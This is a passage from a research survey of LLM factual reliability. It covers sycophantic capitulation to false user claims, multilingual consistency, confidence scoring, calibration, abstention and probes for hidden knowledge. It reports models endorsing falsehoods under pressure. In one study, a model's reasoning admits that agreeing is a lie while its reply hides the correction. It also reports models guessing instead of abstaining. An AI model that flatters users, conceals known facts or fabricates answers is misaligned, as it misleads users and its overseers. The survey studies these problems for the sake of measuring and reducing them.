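The model could still recall most of these facts, but the history interfered. It did worse when shown its own correct answer than when shown nothing. It may have treated that answer as one of the earlier claims it was supposed to disregard, though the difference could also be due to chance. The exact numbers are not stable. In an earlier run with a slightly different setup, the model gave 7 correct answers with the full history instead of 16. Replacing the history made no clear difference for Qwen 3.5 4B and an 8-billion-weight DeepSeek model, because both usually recovered without it being replaced.

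Larger Qwen 3.5 models adopted the false answer less often. The version with 2 billion weights did so in 89.7% of cases, the 4-billion version in 82.6% and the 9-billion version in 55.4%. Each was tested on the questions it had answered correctly, so the sets differed. On the 78 questions they shared, the largest model adopted the false answer 45 percentage points less often than the smallest. Size doesn't always help, since the 1- and 3-billion versions of Llama 3.2 both adopted the false answer about 96% of the time.

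Dutta and colleagues also tested six larger models through online services, including Gemma 4 31B and GPT-OSS 120B. These models gave in only 4 to 22% of the time, 87 cases in all. They gave the right answer in 79 of those cases when asked again in the same conversation and in 75 when asked in a new one, so starting a new conversation did not help in general. But the request in the same conversation explicitly told the models to set aside the user's claims, which a user who believes the false answer is unlikely to do.

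Asking a model to start over may not remove the effect of earlier pressure. *Reset Is Not Recovery* (2026) examined five combinations of model and question set in which pressure had especially lasting effects. With a reset instruction, the average gap between the answers before and after pressure was 0.462. Deleting the strongest pressure message reduced the gap to 0.408, and deleting the medium one as well reduced it to 0.278. The gap came close to zero only when no pressure messages remained in the conversation.

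Deleting the history can also make answers worse, because users' corrections are sometimes right. Dutta and colleagues tested a safeguard that asked a model again in two fresh conversations whenever it changed its answer, and kept the new answer only if both agreed. The safeguard removed the two false answers that had persisted among 200 cases. On a separate set of 200 genuine corrections, it cut the number of correct final answers from 163 to zero, because the fresh conversations did not contain the correction.

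The models also did not reliably distinguish good corrections from bad ones. Across three small models that had already given in, a true correction without evidence produced the right answer in 108 of 115 cases. When the user made a false claim but supplied a verified passage that contradicted it, the models gave the right answer in only 24. They mostly followed the user's claim rather than the evidence.

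### Newer models and longer conversations

*SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) used a harder test than four scripted messages. Claude Sonnet 5 played a mistaken user who adapted each message to the tested model's last reply, for up to 25 turns. Each of 100 conversations began with a question that assumed something false, such as that traffic lights detect cars by weight. By turn 5, GPT-5.6 Terra had endorsed the falsehood in 25% of conversations and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 51%. By turn 25, the figures were 65% and 97%, with Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro in between. Each figure includes 2 to 8 percentage points from conversations in which the model never stated the correct fact.

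These rates are far higher than the 4 to 22% above, but the tests differ in more than length. Dutta and colleagues kept only facts that a model had got right twice, and their user followed a script. Scripts are easier to resist than an adaptive user. DeepSeek V4 Pro gave in by turn 5 in 20% of conversations with a fixed script and in 50% with the adaptive user. Emotional appeals worked best, weakening the model's position on 44% of the turns that used them, compared with 26% of all turns.

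Tang and colleagues also read the reasoning the models produced when they gave in. That reasoning still contained the correct fact in 83% of cases for Gemini and DeepSeek and in 50% for Claude. In the traffic-light conversation, DeepSeek's reasoning described agreeing as a lie and included a plan to add a corrective note, but the reply left the note out. A user who sees only the reply would wrongly conclude that the model didn't know the fact.

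Instructing a model to put accuracy first can make it much less sycophantic. Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), in *FIGS*, tested eight models in everyday conversations with five user messages each. The models were sycophantic in 26 to 64% of the conversations, and nearly all of the failures came after the first reply. The team then used a system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives a model) to tell the models to put accuracy first. GPT-6 Astra's rate fell from 27% to 3% and Gemini 3.8 Flash's from 64% to 7%. The models also became more likely to ignore what users had said about their feelings, but that trade-off is usually worthwhile for factual questions. The rates cover flattery and bad advice as well as false facts, in scenarios chosen to be difficult, so they don't show how often models misstate facts in ordinary use.

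### The same fact in another language

Translating a question changes it more than rewording it in the same language. *Fair Fact-Checking* (2026) measures consistency as the share of claims a model judges correctly in English that it also judges correctly in another language. If a model gets 80 claims right in English and 60 of those right in Bulgarian, its consistency is 75%. *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026) asked 30 models the same questions in six languages. Larger models were more accurate, but several with more than 20 billion weights still did noticeably better in some languages than in others.

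Diskind, Trainin and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge*, used this unevenness to recover more facts. They told models such as Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast to work out where a fact probably came from, translate the question into a suitable language, answer it there and translate the answer back. This raised accuracy by 16 percentage points on facts that Wikipedia covers in all the languages tested. Reasoning in the original language raised it by only 7 points, and always using English as the intermediate language raised it by 12, so the extra reasoning explains only part of the gain.

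They also tried answering each question in many languages and combining the answers. For facts that had a Wikipedia article in only one of the languages, accuracy rose by more than 44 points when a question counted as correct if any attempt was right, but by only about 21 points with the best method of choosing one answer. A majority vote can go wrong here because the model may recall a local fact in only one or two languages and guess in the rest.

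Training for consistency involves trade-offs. *PolyFact* (von Rad, Arts and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods on 60,000 facts in 12 languages and found that none was best on every measure. Training on correct answers gave the highest accuracy on questions like those in the training data, but not the most consistent answers. The method that most improved consistency didn't carry over to questions the model had to answer in its own words.

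### How to question a model

A careful questioner should start with a question that doesn't suggest an answer, and should explicitly ask for accuracy. For the Boardwalk question, the questioner might write five wordings, including one that starts from the band and asks where it first played. Each wording should go into a new conversation, so that earlier answers and the questioner's reactions can't influence later answers. Asking each wording several times is also worthwhile, because it shows how much the answer varies by chance, though it can't show whether the wording is misleading.

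Asking five wordings of a question three times each gives 15 answers. If nearly all of them imply Oasis, the answer at least doesn't depend on the wording, though how much confidence that agreement justifies is a separate question. If they split between Oasis and Blur, the questioner should treat the fact as unsettled and ask about each candidate in a separate conversation. For a local fact, it makes sense to ask in the local language too, and to look up a single answer that differs from the rest before dismissing it.

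If someone disputes the answer, opening a new conversation is a better way to find out who is right than arguing in the same one. The new conversation should present both answers without saying who favours which, and include any evidence for either. The questioner should also read that evidence, because models often follow a claim even when an accompanying passage contradicts it.

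## How can one tell which answers to trust?

Anyone who relies on a model for many facts can't check them all. They can decide which answers to check first by using a confidence score, a number that should be higher for right answers than for wrong ones. The five main ways to get such a score from a model's outputs differ in how much computation and access to the model they need.

### Signals in the output

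The score that takes the least extra computation is the probability the model gave to the words of its answer, which it computes anyway. If it gave 0.8 to "Bobby" and then 0.9 to "Paterson", the full name has a probability of 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. For services that don't reveal these probabilities, *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) describes using a separate open model to score the text, but the score then reflects the second model's uncertainty, not the first's.

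Word probabilities can also mislead. A model that is certain that the answer is Oasis may divide its probability among "Oasis", "It was Oasis" and "The band was Oasis", so each looks doubtful. Thinking before answering can make an answer look more certain than it is. Once the model has chosen a name in its thinking, it will probably give that name a probability near 1, even if a second run of thinking would have led to a different name.

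*Predicting Training Exposure and Response Reliability in a Small Language Model* (Suslov, 2026) describes an alternative that Kadavath and colleagues introduced in 2022, in which the model judges a proposed answer. The user puts the question and the answer into a new prompt, asks whether the answer is true or false, and reads the probability of "True". This takes one more short prompt and again requires output probabilities. Kadavath and colleagues also trained an extra component to predict, before the model answers, whether it will get the question right.

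A user can also ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage. This adds only a few words and works with any service. But the percentage is generated text like the rest of the answer, and it may not match the probabilities the model computes.

Repeated sampling also works with any service. The user asks the same question several times and counts how often the most common answer appears. Ten samples cost ten times as much as one. *Why language models hallucinate* describes asking an open model for the researcher Adam Kalai's birthday, but only if it knew the date. In three attempts the model answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, although his birthday is in autumn. The disagreement between the answers shows that the model was guessing, which a reader who saw only one of them might have missed.

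Counting identical answers works well for dates and names, but longer answers rarely match word for word. Semantic entropy solves this by grouping answers that mean the same thing. *HalluScan* (2026) describes the usual procedure, in which a small language model compares the sampled answers in pairs and groups two together if each implies the other. If the groups contain shares p₁, p₂ and so on of the answers, the semantic entropy is −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …), where ln is the natural logarithm.

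Suppose that of ten answers to the Boardwalk question, six mean Oasis, three mean Blur and one means Pulp. The entropy is 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90. Dividing by the highest possible value, ln 10 = 2.30, gives 0.39. Ten different wordings of "Oasis" would score 0, and ten different bands would score 1.

Ten answers make 45 pairs, each compared in both directions, so the procedure can take 90 comparisons in addition to the sampling. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) adapts this procedure to a single claim. It samples 25 answers, groups them by whether they support the claim, contradict it or do neither, and computes the entropy over the three groups. To avoid repeated sampling, *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) trains probes to estimate semantic entropy from a model's activations.

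### Calibration and ranking

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its success rate, so that about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Correct | Share correct | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 5 | 4 | 80% | 10 points |
| 60% | 5 | 2 | 40% | 20 points |

The calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each group. Here it is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 20 = 15 percentage points. A real test needs far more answers, because one more correct answer in a group of five changes that group's success rate by 20 points.

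The model gets six of the ten questions right. If it answers only the five in the confident group, its accuracy rises from 60% to 80%, but it gives up two correct answers. This kind of selection works better when right answers have higher scores than wrong ones. AUROC measures how often they do, counting a tie as half. Calibration is a different property, as three ways of assigning confidence to the same ten answers show.

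| Confidence given to the ten answers | Calibration error | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 90% or 60%, as above | 15 points | 0.71 |
| 60% for every answer | 0 points | 0.50 |
| 51% for right answers, 50% for wrong ones | 49.4 points | 1.00 |

The model in the second row is perfectly calibrated, but its scores are useless for deciding which answers to check. The third model's scores separate right answers from wrong ones perfectly, even though they are badly calibrated. Anyone with some questions whose answers are known could correct those scores by measuring how often answers scored 51% and 50% are right. The same correction can't help the second model, because all its answers have the same score. A scientist who can test only the ten best candidates mainly needs good ranking, while someone deciding whether a single answer is safe enough to act on needs calibration.

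For similar reasons, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) warn in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* against using calibration error to measure how often a model makes things up. A model that is always wrong and always states 0% confidence has a calibration error of zero. They also report that in mid-2025 most models had calibration errors above 70% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions. Every model then scored below 30% on the exam. Artificial Analysis (2026), a benchmarking firm, measured 59% accuracy for Claude Fable 5.1 in September, so the calibration figures may no longer hold for the best models.

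Pre-training tends to calibrate the probabilities a model gives to its words, but the model can still make things up. If the training text never mentions someone's birthday, a calibrated model might give each date a probability of about 1 in 365, pick one, and almost certainly be wrong. Kalai and colleagues proved a more general result for facts that follow no pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a pre-trained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Facts that appear once matter because their number indicates how many never appeared, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing.

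Later training can teach a model to decline such questions, but it can also make the model overconfident. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) partly attributes this overconfidence to training on people's ratings, which rewards confident answers whether or not they are right.

### When to say "I don't know"

Most benchmarks discourage abstention, or declining to answer, by giving one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 of 100 questions and has a 10% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. Guessing raises its average score from 60 to 64 but adds an average of 36 false answers. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that only one gave any credit for expressing uncertainty, and that credit was minimal. They argue that developers choose between models partly on these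 scores and so keep producing models that guess.

A penalty for errors changes when a model should answer. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses L points, a model with probability p of being right has an expected score of p − (1 − p)L if it answers and 0 if it abstains. It should therefore answer only if p is greater than L/(1 + L). The next table applies this rule to the ten answers in the calibration example.

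| Penalty per error | Answer if chance of being right exceeds | Points from the 90% group | Points from the 60% group | Best policy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0% | 4 | 2 | Answer everything |
| 1 | 50% | 3 | −1 | Answer the 90% group |
| 3 | 75% | 1 | −7 | Answer the 90% group |
| 9 | 90% | −5 | −25 | Answer nothing |

Poor calibration can lead the model to choose the wrong policy. With a penalty of 1, it should answer whenever its chance of being right is above 50%. It states 60% confidence for the second group, so it would answer those questions and lose a point, because only 40% of those answers are right.

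The scoring rule can change which of two models ranks higher. On SimpleQA, the set of short, difficult questions described earlier, Kalai and colleagues found that OpenAI's o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong and declined 2.6%, while OpenAI's GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong and declined 63.2%. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy alone, but with a penalty of 1 per error it scores −56.2 and GPT-5-mini scores −4.8. GPT-5-mini's lower accuracy mostly reflected caution rather than a lack of knowledge, because when the researchers told both models that "I don't know" would receive no credit, it guessed almost every time and its accuracy rose to 21.8%, slightly above o4-mini's 20.2%.

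Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty for a wrong answer in each benchmark question, so that a model can adjust its caution to the stakes. Models don't yet do this well. When the prompt described scoring equivalent to a penalty of 3 or 9 points for each wrong answer, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 all scored below zero on SimpleQA, so each would have done better by declining every question. Real users also rarely say how serious an error would be.

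The researchers then tested a simple use of repeated sampling on the same four models. Each model answered every question twice and judged whether its two answers were consistent. It gave the first answer if they were and abstained otherwise. The table shows the results, in percentages, when no penalty was stated. The figures for wrong and declined answers are derived from rounded scores, so they may be off by a point or two.

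| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Correct with check | Wrong with check | Declined with check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 28 | 1 | 61 | 9 | 30 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 44 | 7 | 42 | 14 | 44 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 47 | 4 | 36 | 15 | 49 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 30 | 33 | 34 | 20 | 46 |

For the first three models, the check removed about two thirds of the errors, along with some correct answers. It is still worth using for most purposes, although a developer competing on accuracy alone would leave it out. For every 100 questions put to GPT-5, the check removed about 30 wrong answers and about 7 correct ones. It requires a second answer to each question and a comparison of the two.

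Developers can also train models to abstain. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) used reinforcement learning that gave some reward for "I don't know". A moderate reward significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

### How current models score

The most useful recent figures come from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a closed-book benchmark in which models must answer without search or other tools. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, models must write their own answers to its 3,000 questions instead of choosing from a list. The questions cover business, law, health, software engineering, science and the humanities. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, with no penalty for abstaining.

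The table derives the full breakdown for four models from their published scores. The last column includes a few partly correct answers.

| Model | Benchmark version and date | Correct | Wrong | Declined or partial |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | v1, spring 2026 | 57% | 37% | 6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | v1, September 2026 | 65% | 22% | 13% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | v1, September 2026 | 67% | 24% | 9% |
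| Claude Fable 5.2 | v1.1, late 2026 | 79% | 12% | 9% |

Progress has been fast. In November 2025, frontier models scored only slightly above zero, so they gave barely more right answers than wrong ones (Artificial Analysis, 2025). Fable 5.2 scores 67. The table understates the improvement, because Version 1.1 also dropped questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. In November, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra second to Fable 5.2 in accuracy.

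Knowing more doesn't always make a model more reliable. Fable 5.1 got more questions right than Fable 5, but it also attempted more questions it couldn't answer, and their net scores were level. GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy of any model in the spring, but Artificial Analysis ranked it third on net score, at 20. Gemini 3.1 Pro led with 33.

Artificial Analysis also publishes a hallucination rate, which is easy to misread because it is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model didn't get right, not by all questions. Out of every 100 questions, Fable 5.2 fails to get 21 right and gives a wrong answer to 12 of those, so its rate is about 57%. But only about one in eight of the answers it gives is wrong.

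A model can have a low rate simply because it declines most questions. Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest rate, 4%, but a model with only 1.7 billion weights has a rate of 8%, and a model that small is unlikely to know many of the answers. However, a model can become more cautious without becoming less accurate. The rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, and Artificial Analysis (2026) found no loss of accuracy.

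### False answers that a model repeats

A model that has stored the wrong band for the Boardwalk will answer "Blur" every time, so its semantic entropy will be zero. It will probably also assign "Blur" a high probability, judge the answer true and state high confidence. All five signals compare the model's outputs with one another or with its own probabilities, so none of them can detect a consistent error. A model that has stored the right answer but has an incentive to hide it could produce the same pattern. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) explains that semantic entropy targets confabulations, answers that a model makes up, which are only a subset of its false statements.

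The experiment with two answers roughly shows how common repeated errors are. Among the answers that passed the consistency check, about 13% of Gemini 3 Pro's were wrong, 25% of GPT-5's, 29% of Grok 4's and 37% of Claude Opus 4.5's. More samples would have exposed some of these errors, since a model can make the same wrong guess twice by chance. SimpleQA is deliberately difficult, so these percentages should be lower for ordinary questions.

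Agreement may also be weaker evidence of correctness in some models than in others. Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2024), in *How Reliable are LLMs as Knowledge Bases*, studied 26 models, all now old. After a model had answered a question, they gave it 20 multiple-choice versions that included its original answer, three alternatives and an "unsure" option. Models tended to stick to their answers more when they were right, which makes agreement a useful signal. But larger models also stuck to their wrong answers more than smaller models did. In two of the three prompt formats, the correlation between a model's consistency on right answers and on wrong ones was about 0.8. An agreement cut-off that works for one model may therefore let through many more errors from another.

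Asking a second model can help, but large models learn from much of the same text and may share the same misconceptions. Documents, measurements and experts provide more independent evidence. Someone with a large batch of confident answers should check a random sample of them against such sources, as well as checking the doubtful answers. If 5 of 50 sampled confident answers are false, roughly 10% of the remaining confident answers are probably false too, however consistently the model repeats them.

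## Do models know more than their answers show?

If a model always answers "Blur" to the Boardwalk question, its outputs give no sign of the error, but its activations might. Suppose that when the model processes "Oasis" as the answer, its activations show the pattern that usually accompanies correct answers. The model would then hold information that its answers don't show, and someone with access to the activations could recover it. Researchers have found cases that look like this, but they disagree about how common they are and how often recovering the information requires access to the activations.

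### Knowledge as ranking

To test for hidden information, researchers need a single scale for measuring both what a model's outputs reveal and what its activations contain. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) proposed a scale based on ranking. They collect plausible answers to a question, some correct and some wrong, and use the model to score each one. They then pair every correct answer with every wrong one. The model's knowledge of the fact, written K, is the share of pairs in which the correct answer scores higher. If K is 1, the model knows the fact perfectly.

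K can be computed from external scores, which use only the model's output probabilities, or from internal scores, which can also use its activations. A model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if an internal score gives a higher average K than every external score, by a statistically significant margin.

Here are invented scores for five answers to the Boardwalk question. The fourth column is the probability the model assigns to "True" when it judges a proposed answer.

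| Answer | Correct? | Probability of giving this answer | Probability of "True" | Probe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blur | No | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Oasis | Yes | 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.45 |
| Pulp | No | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.06 |
| The group Oasis | Yes | 0.02 | 0.85 | 0.30 |
| Suede | No | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.03 |

Two correct and three wrong answers make six pairs. The probability of giving each answer ranks "Oasis" above Pulp and Suede, and "The group Oasis" above only Suede, so K is 3/6, or 0.5. The probability of "True" puts only one pair in the wrong order ("The group Oasis" against Blur), so K is 5/6, or 0.83. The probe puts all six pairs in the right order, so its K is 1, which is 20% higher than the best external score. If the same gap appeared across many facts, the model would have hidden knowledge of them.

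Like AUROC, K depends only on the order of the scores, so it doesn't matter that all the probe's scores are below 0.5. But Gekhman and colleagues calculate K separately for each question. A score that measures only how familiar a question is might give 0.9 to every answer to a familiar question and 0.1 to every answer to an unfamiliar one. Its AUROC over a whole test could be high, because models get familiar questions right more often, but its K would be zero, because the score never ranks one answer to a question above another.

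### What the activations added

Gekhman and colleagues tested three open models from 2023 and 2024 with 7 to 9 billion weights: Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B. Each model answered about 1,700 questions asking who someone is married to, who wrote a book, which record label represents a musician, or which company makes a product. The answers to these questions are hard to guess and easy to mark. For each question, the researchers took the model's top answer and 1,000 more sampled at random, and added the reference answer if it was missing. A separate language model marked each answer as correct or wrong.

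The three external scores were the probability of the answer's words, the same probability adjusted for length, and the probability that the model judges the answer correct. The internal score came from a linear probe trained on 2,000 other questions that the model had answered correctly. For each question, the training data included the correct answer and a wrong one that the model gave when sampled more randomly. If the wrong answers had come from questions the model couldn't answer, the probe might have learned to detect unfamiliar subjects instead of wrong answers.

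The probe had a higher average K than every external score in all 12 combinations of model and question type. The average relative gap was 40%, equivalent to a rise from 0.5 to 0.7. The gap was 14% for Llama and 57% for Gemma.

One question was which company makes the Volvo B58. The B58 is a bus from Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76 and "Volvo" 0.01. When asked to judge each candidate answer, it gave "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group" the same probability of being correct, 0.98. The probe ranked both forms of the right answer above all four wrong ones.

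The model's own judgement was the best external score in every comparison. These models could therefore often recognise a correct answer that they were unlikely to give, and an observer could detect this without looking at their activations.

### Answers the model never gives

Gemma never answered "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 samples. For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the reference answer above every wrong candidate even though the model had never produced it. This share falls to 7.2% if it includes only questions where the model produced no correct answer in any form and gave the reference answer a probability below 1%.

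Luck probably can't explain much of this. The models averaged more than 200 different answers per question about marriages, so a random ranking would seldom put the right one first. The probe also hadn't simply learned to prefer answers that the model was likely to give. All the correct answers in its training were the model's top answers, so that preference would have pushed the missing answers down the ranking. Marking errors are a bigger concern, because one wrong mark can create or destroy a perfect ranking. The researchers checked 1,080 marks by hand and estimated that 91 to 100% of the answers marked correct were in fact correct, depending on the question type.

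The practical benefit was small. The next table gives the average accuracy of the three models for each method of choosing one answer.

| Method of choosing | Correct |
| --- | --- |
| The model's top answer | 21.2% |
| Most common of 1,000 samples | 22.0% |
| Sample with the highest output probability | 22.3% |
| Sample with the highest probe score | 23.7% |
| Highest probe score after adding the reference answer | 32.0% |
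| Perfect choice among the samples | 44.3% |

Using the probe to choose among 1,000 sampled answers per question improved accuracy by 12% in relative terms, but by only 2.5 percentage points. Adding the reference answer to the candidates would have raised the relative improvement to 52%. Doing so requires already having the answer, but the result shows how much accuracy the models lost by never producing some of the answers the probe would have chosen.

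The last row points to another limit. The models produced at least one right answer for 44.3% of the questions, but the probe picked a right one for only 23.7%. Gekhman and colleagues suggest that many of the right answers the probe missed were guesses. If so, a model that gives the right answer once in 1,000 tries may know less than one that never gives it but ranks it first.

### A model that always says yes

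A probe can also look impressive because the model's answers poorly reflect its output probabilities. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) gave models a set of premises and a proposed conclusion, and asked whether the conclusion followed. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid. The others differed from a valid one by a single change in meaning, such as swapping which of two software components had passed its tests. Qwen3-0.6B, a model with 0.6 billion weights, answered YES every time and so got half right.

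A linear probe on the model's activations ranked valid conclusions above invalid ones with an AUROC of 0.964. The researchers had trained the probe on arguments with other logical structures, so it couldn't have memorised which structures were valid. Its performance suggested that the model was very good at telling valid conclusions from invalid ones, although the model's answers showed no such ability.

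Villuri and colleagues then took the scores the model computes for the words YES and NO just before it answers, and subtracted the NO score from the YES score to get a margin. This margin ranked the conclusions with an AUROC of 0.887, without a probe or any training. Most of the information had therefore reached the output probabilities.

The model still always said YES because it answers YES whenever the margin is above 0, and the margin was always positive. For example, if two valid conclusions had margins of 5 and 4 and two invalid ones had margins of 2 and 1, the model would say YES to all four and get two right. With a threshold of 3, it would get all four right without any change to its computation.

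The researchers fitted one threshold on 29 of the 30 logical structures, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for each structure. The best threshold was about 2.9, and accuracy rose from 50% to 81%. Setting the threshold at the median margin worked just as well, and it requires no labeled examples, only the information that half the conclusions are valid.

Adding four worked examples to the prompt had nearly the same effect. The examples lowered the average margin from 4.6 standard deviations above the threshold to almost exactly zero. Accuracy rose to 82%, while the ranking of the conclusions stayed largely the same. A user who can't see the model's probabilities can therefore often make this correction by giving examples of both answers. Letting the model reason at length raised accuracy to 90%, which is higher than any threshold could achieve, so reasoning must have improved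 the ranking as well.

The model already had the bias towards YES after pre-training, so training on people's ratings didn't cause it. The wording of the prompt matters a lot. Across five models and 90 combinations of wording, answer labels and answer order, accuracy fell as the average margin moved away from the threshold, with a rank correlation of −0.93. The ranking changed much less. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise separates a general default towards "yes" from the signal for each item in Qwen3.5-9B.

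The problem was much smaller in larger models.

| Measure | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy of the written answer | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy with a fitted threshold | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |
| AUROC of the margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUROC of the probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| Probe's advantage, before rounding | 0.076 | 0.010 | 0.008 |

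The 8B model gave worse written answers than the 4B model because 113 of its 1,200 answers included neither YES nor NO. Reading the margin also avoids this problem.

### Miscalibrated, concealed or absent

Villuri and colleagues use the margin and the probe together to diagnose a model whose answers are no better than chance.

| Case | Margin's ranking | Probe's ranking | What can recover the answer |
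| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Miscalibrated | Good | Good | A better threshold or worked examples |
| Concealed | Near chance | Good | Access to the activations |
| Absent | Near chance | Near chance | Neither |

"Concealed" describes where the information is and doesn't imply that the model intends to hide it. "Absent" means only that a linear probe found nothing. A more complex probe might find something, and a model that can't work out an answer immediately might do so if it reasons first.

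One model can fit more than one case. On the logic items, Qwen3-0.6B was mostly miscalibrated, though the probe also detected a small amount of concealed information that the margin missed. A second task came closer to the other two cases. The model was given a list of an ant's moves on a grid and judged whether the ant would end at a given position. Every wrong position was the correct end point of another path, so the position alone didn't reveal the answer. On paths of four to six moves, the margin scored 0.538 and the probe 0.581, so there was almost nothing to recover. On paths of two or three moves, the margin scored 0.587 and the probe 0.704. The model had apparently worked out part of the answer, much of which didn't reach its output.

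A threshold can't fix every failure of the output. When the prompt told the 4B model to answer "B" for valid conclusions and "A" for invalid ones, the margin had an AUROC of 0.03 under one ordering of the options. This margin ranked the conclusions almost perfectly backwards, apparently because the model had swapped the two letters.

Probes also have weaknesses. With the premises removed from the logic items, a probe still scored 0.817, so it could often spot an invalid conclusion because the sentence was implausible. The premises mattered most when the invalid sentence used the same words with their roles swapped, where the probe scored 0.915 with the premises and 0.592 without them.

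### Does a threshold explain hidden facts?

Villuri and colleagues conclude that most of what earlier researchers called hidden knowledge is already in the output probabilities. That is a fair criticism of studies that compare a probe with a model's written answers, but it doesn't explain the gap that Gekhman and colleagues found. Moving a threshold changes which answers a model accepts, but not their order, and K depends only on the order. Gekhman and colleagues' probe also beat their best external score, which was itself a form of margin because it compared the model's probabilities for just two options, "correct" and "incorrect".

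The criticism does apply to *Causal Tongue-Tie* (Ding and Zhang, 2026). Ding and Zhang asked models 80 questions about fictional worlds in which, for example, smoking prevents lung cancer. A probe recovered the answer the prompt supported at least 97% of the time in all eight models, which ranged from 0.5 to 72 billion weights. The models' Yes or No answers were right only 35 to 53% of the time, and larger models did no better. This suggests scale alone doesn't close the gap between activations and answers. But Ding and Zhang compared the probe with the answers, not with the ranking of the Yes and No probabilities, so some of these failures may reflect miscalibration rather than concealed knowledge. The prompts also supplied the evidence, so the questions tested whether models use what they have just read, not whether they recall stored facts.

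*Revealing economic facts* (Buckmann, Nguyen and Hill, 2025), a Bank of England working paper, found that a linear regression on open models' activations estimated figures such as county unemployment and company assets better than the models' written answers did. The same uncertainty applies to this result, since the regression had learned from true figures, which gave it an advantage over a model that simply answers.

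Gekhman and colleagues' probe had a similar advantage, since it was trained on 2,000 questions with marked answers while the external scores were not trained. Some of the 40% gap may therefore come from the training rather than from information that only the activations contain. A fairer comparison would be with a classifier trained on the output probabilities and the text of the answers. Villuri and colleagues found that when 4B models wrote their own conclusions, ten features of the visible text, such as its length, predicted correctness better than a probe did (AUROC of about 0.95 versus 0.82). Text features should have less of an advantage on Gekhman and colleagues' questions, because nearly every answer is a short name.

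Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, ran this kind of comparison on cybersecurity questions. They trained a classifier on everything visible from outside the model, including the question, the answer, the output probabilities and the agreement between repeated samples, then measured how much adding the activations improved its predictions. AUROC rose by 0.039 for Llama 3.1 8B on multiple-choice questions, but by only about 0.004 when models had to recall catalogue codes.

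The smaller figure is weak evidence against hidden facts. For Qwen 2.5 7B, a classifier that used only the code itself scored 0.983, and the same codes could appear in both the training and test data. The classifier had probably learned which codes exist, which left little room for the activations to improve the score. The result on multiple-choice questions is more informative and suggests that using activations has a real but modest benefit.

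Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, also found that probes partly repeat what outputs already show. His probes predicted how badly a model would do at guessing the next token, not whether a statement was true. Controlling for the model's confidence removed 60% of the probes' signal on average across 14 models. The remaining signal varied greatly between models, and among the Llama models it survived in the 1-billion-weight version but not in the 3- or 8-billion-weight versions. Such differences might help explain why Gekhman and colleagues found a much smaller gap for Llama than for Gemma.

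The two main studies also differ in how much a probe could improve on the models' outputs. At 8B, the margin already put 98% of the pairs of logic items in the right order, so a probe could add at most 2 percentage points. The probe corrected nearly half of the remaining errors. On Gekhman and colleagues' questions, the models usually gave wrong answers, which left much more room for improvement.

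Recall may also differ from logic because it depends on what a particular model has stored, whereas a logic item contains everything needed to solve it. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict from a question whether a model would answer it correctly, using either that model's own activations or those of other models. On questions that some models got right and others got wrong, probes on the model's own activations had an advantage of about 5% for factual questions and none for mathematics. A model's activations therefore seem to carry some information about its recall that other models' activations lack. But predicting that a model will fail is easier than identifying the answer it missed.

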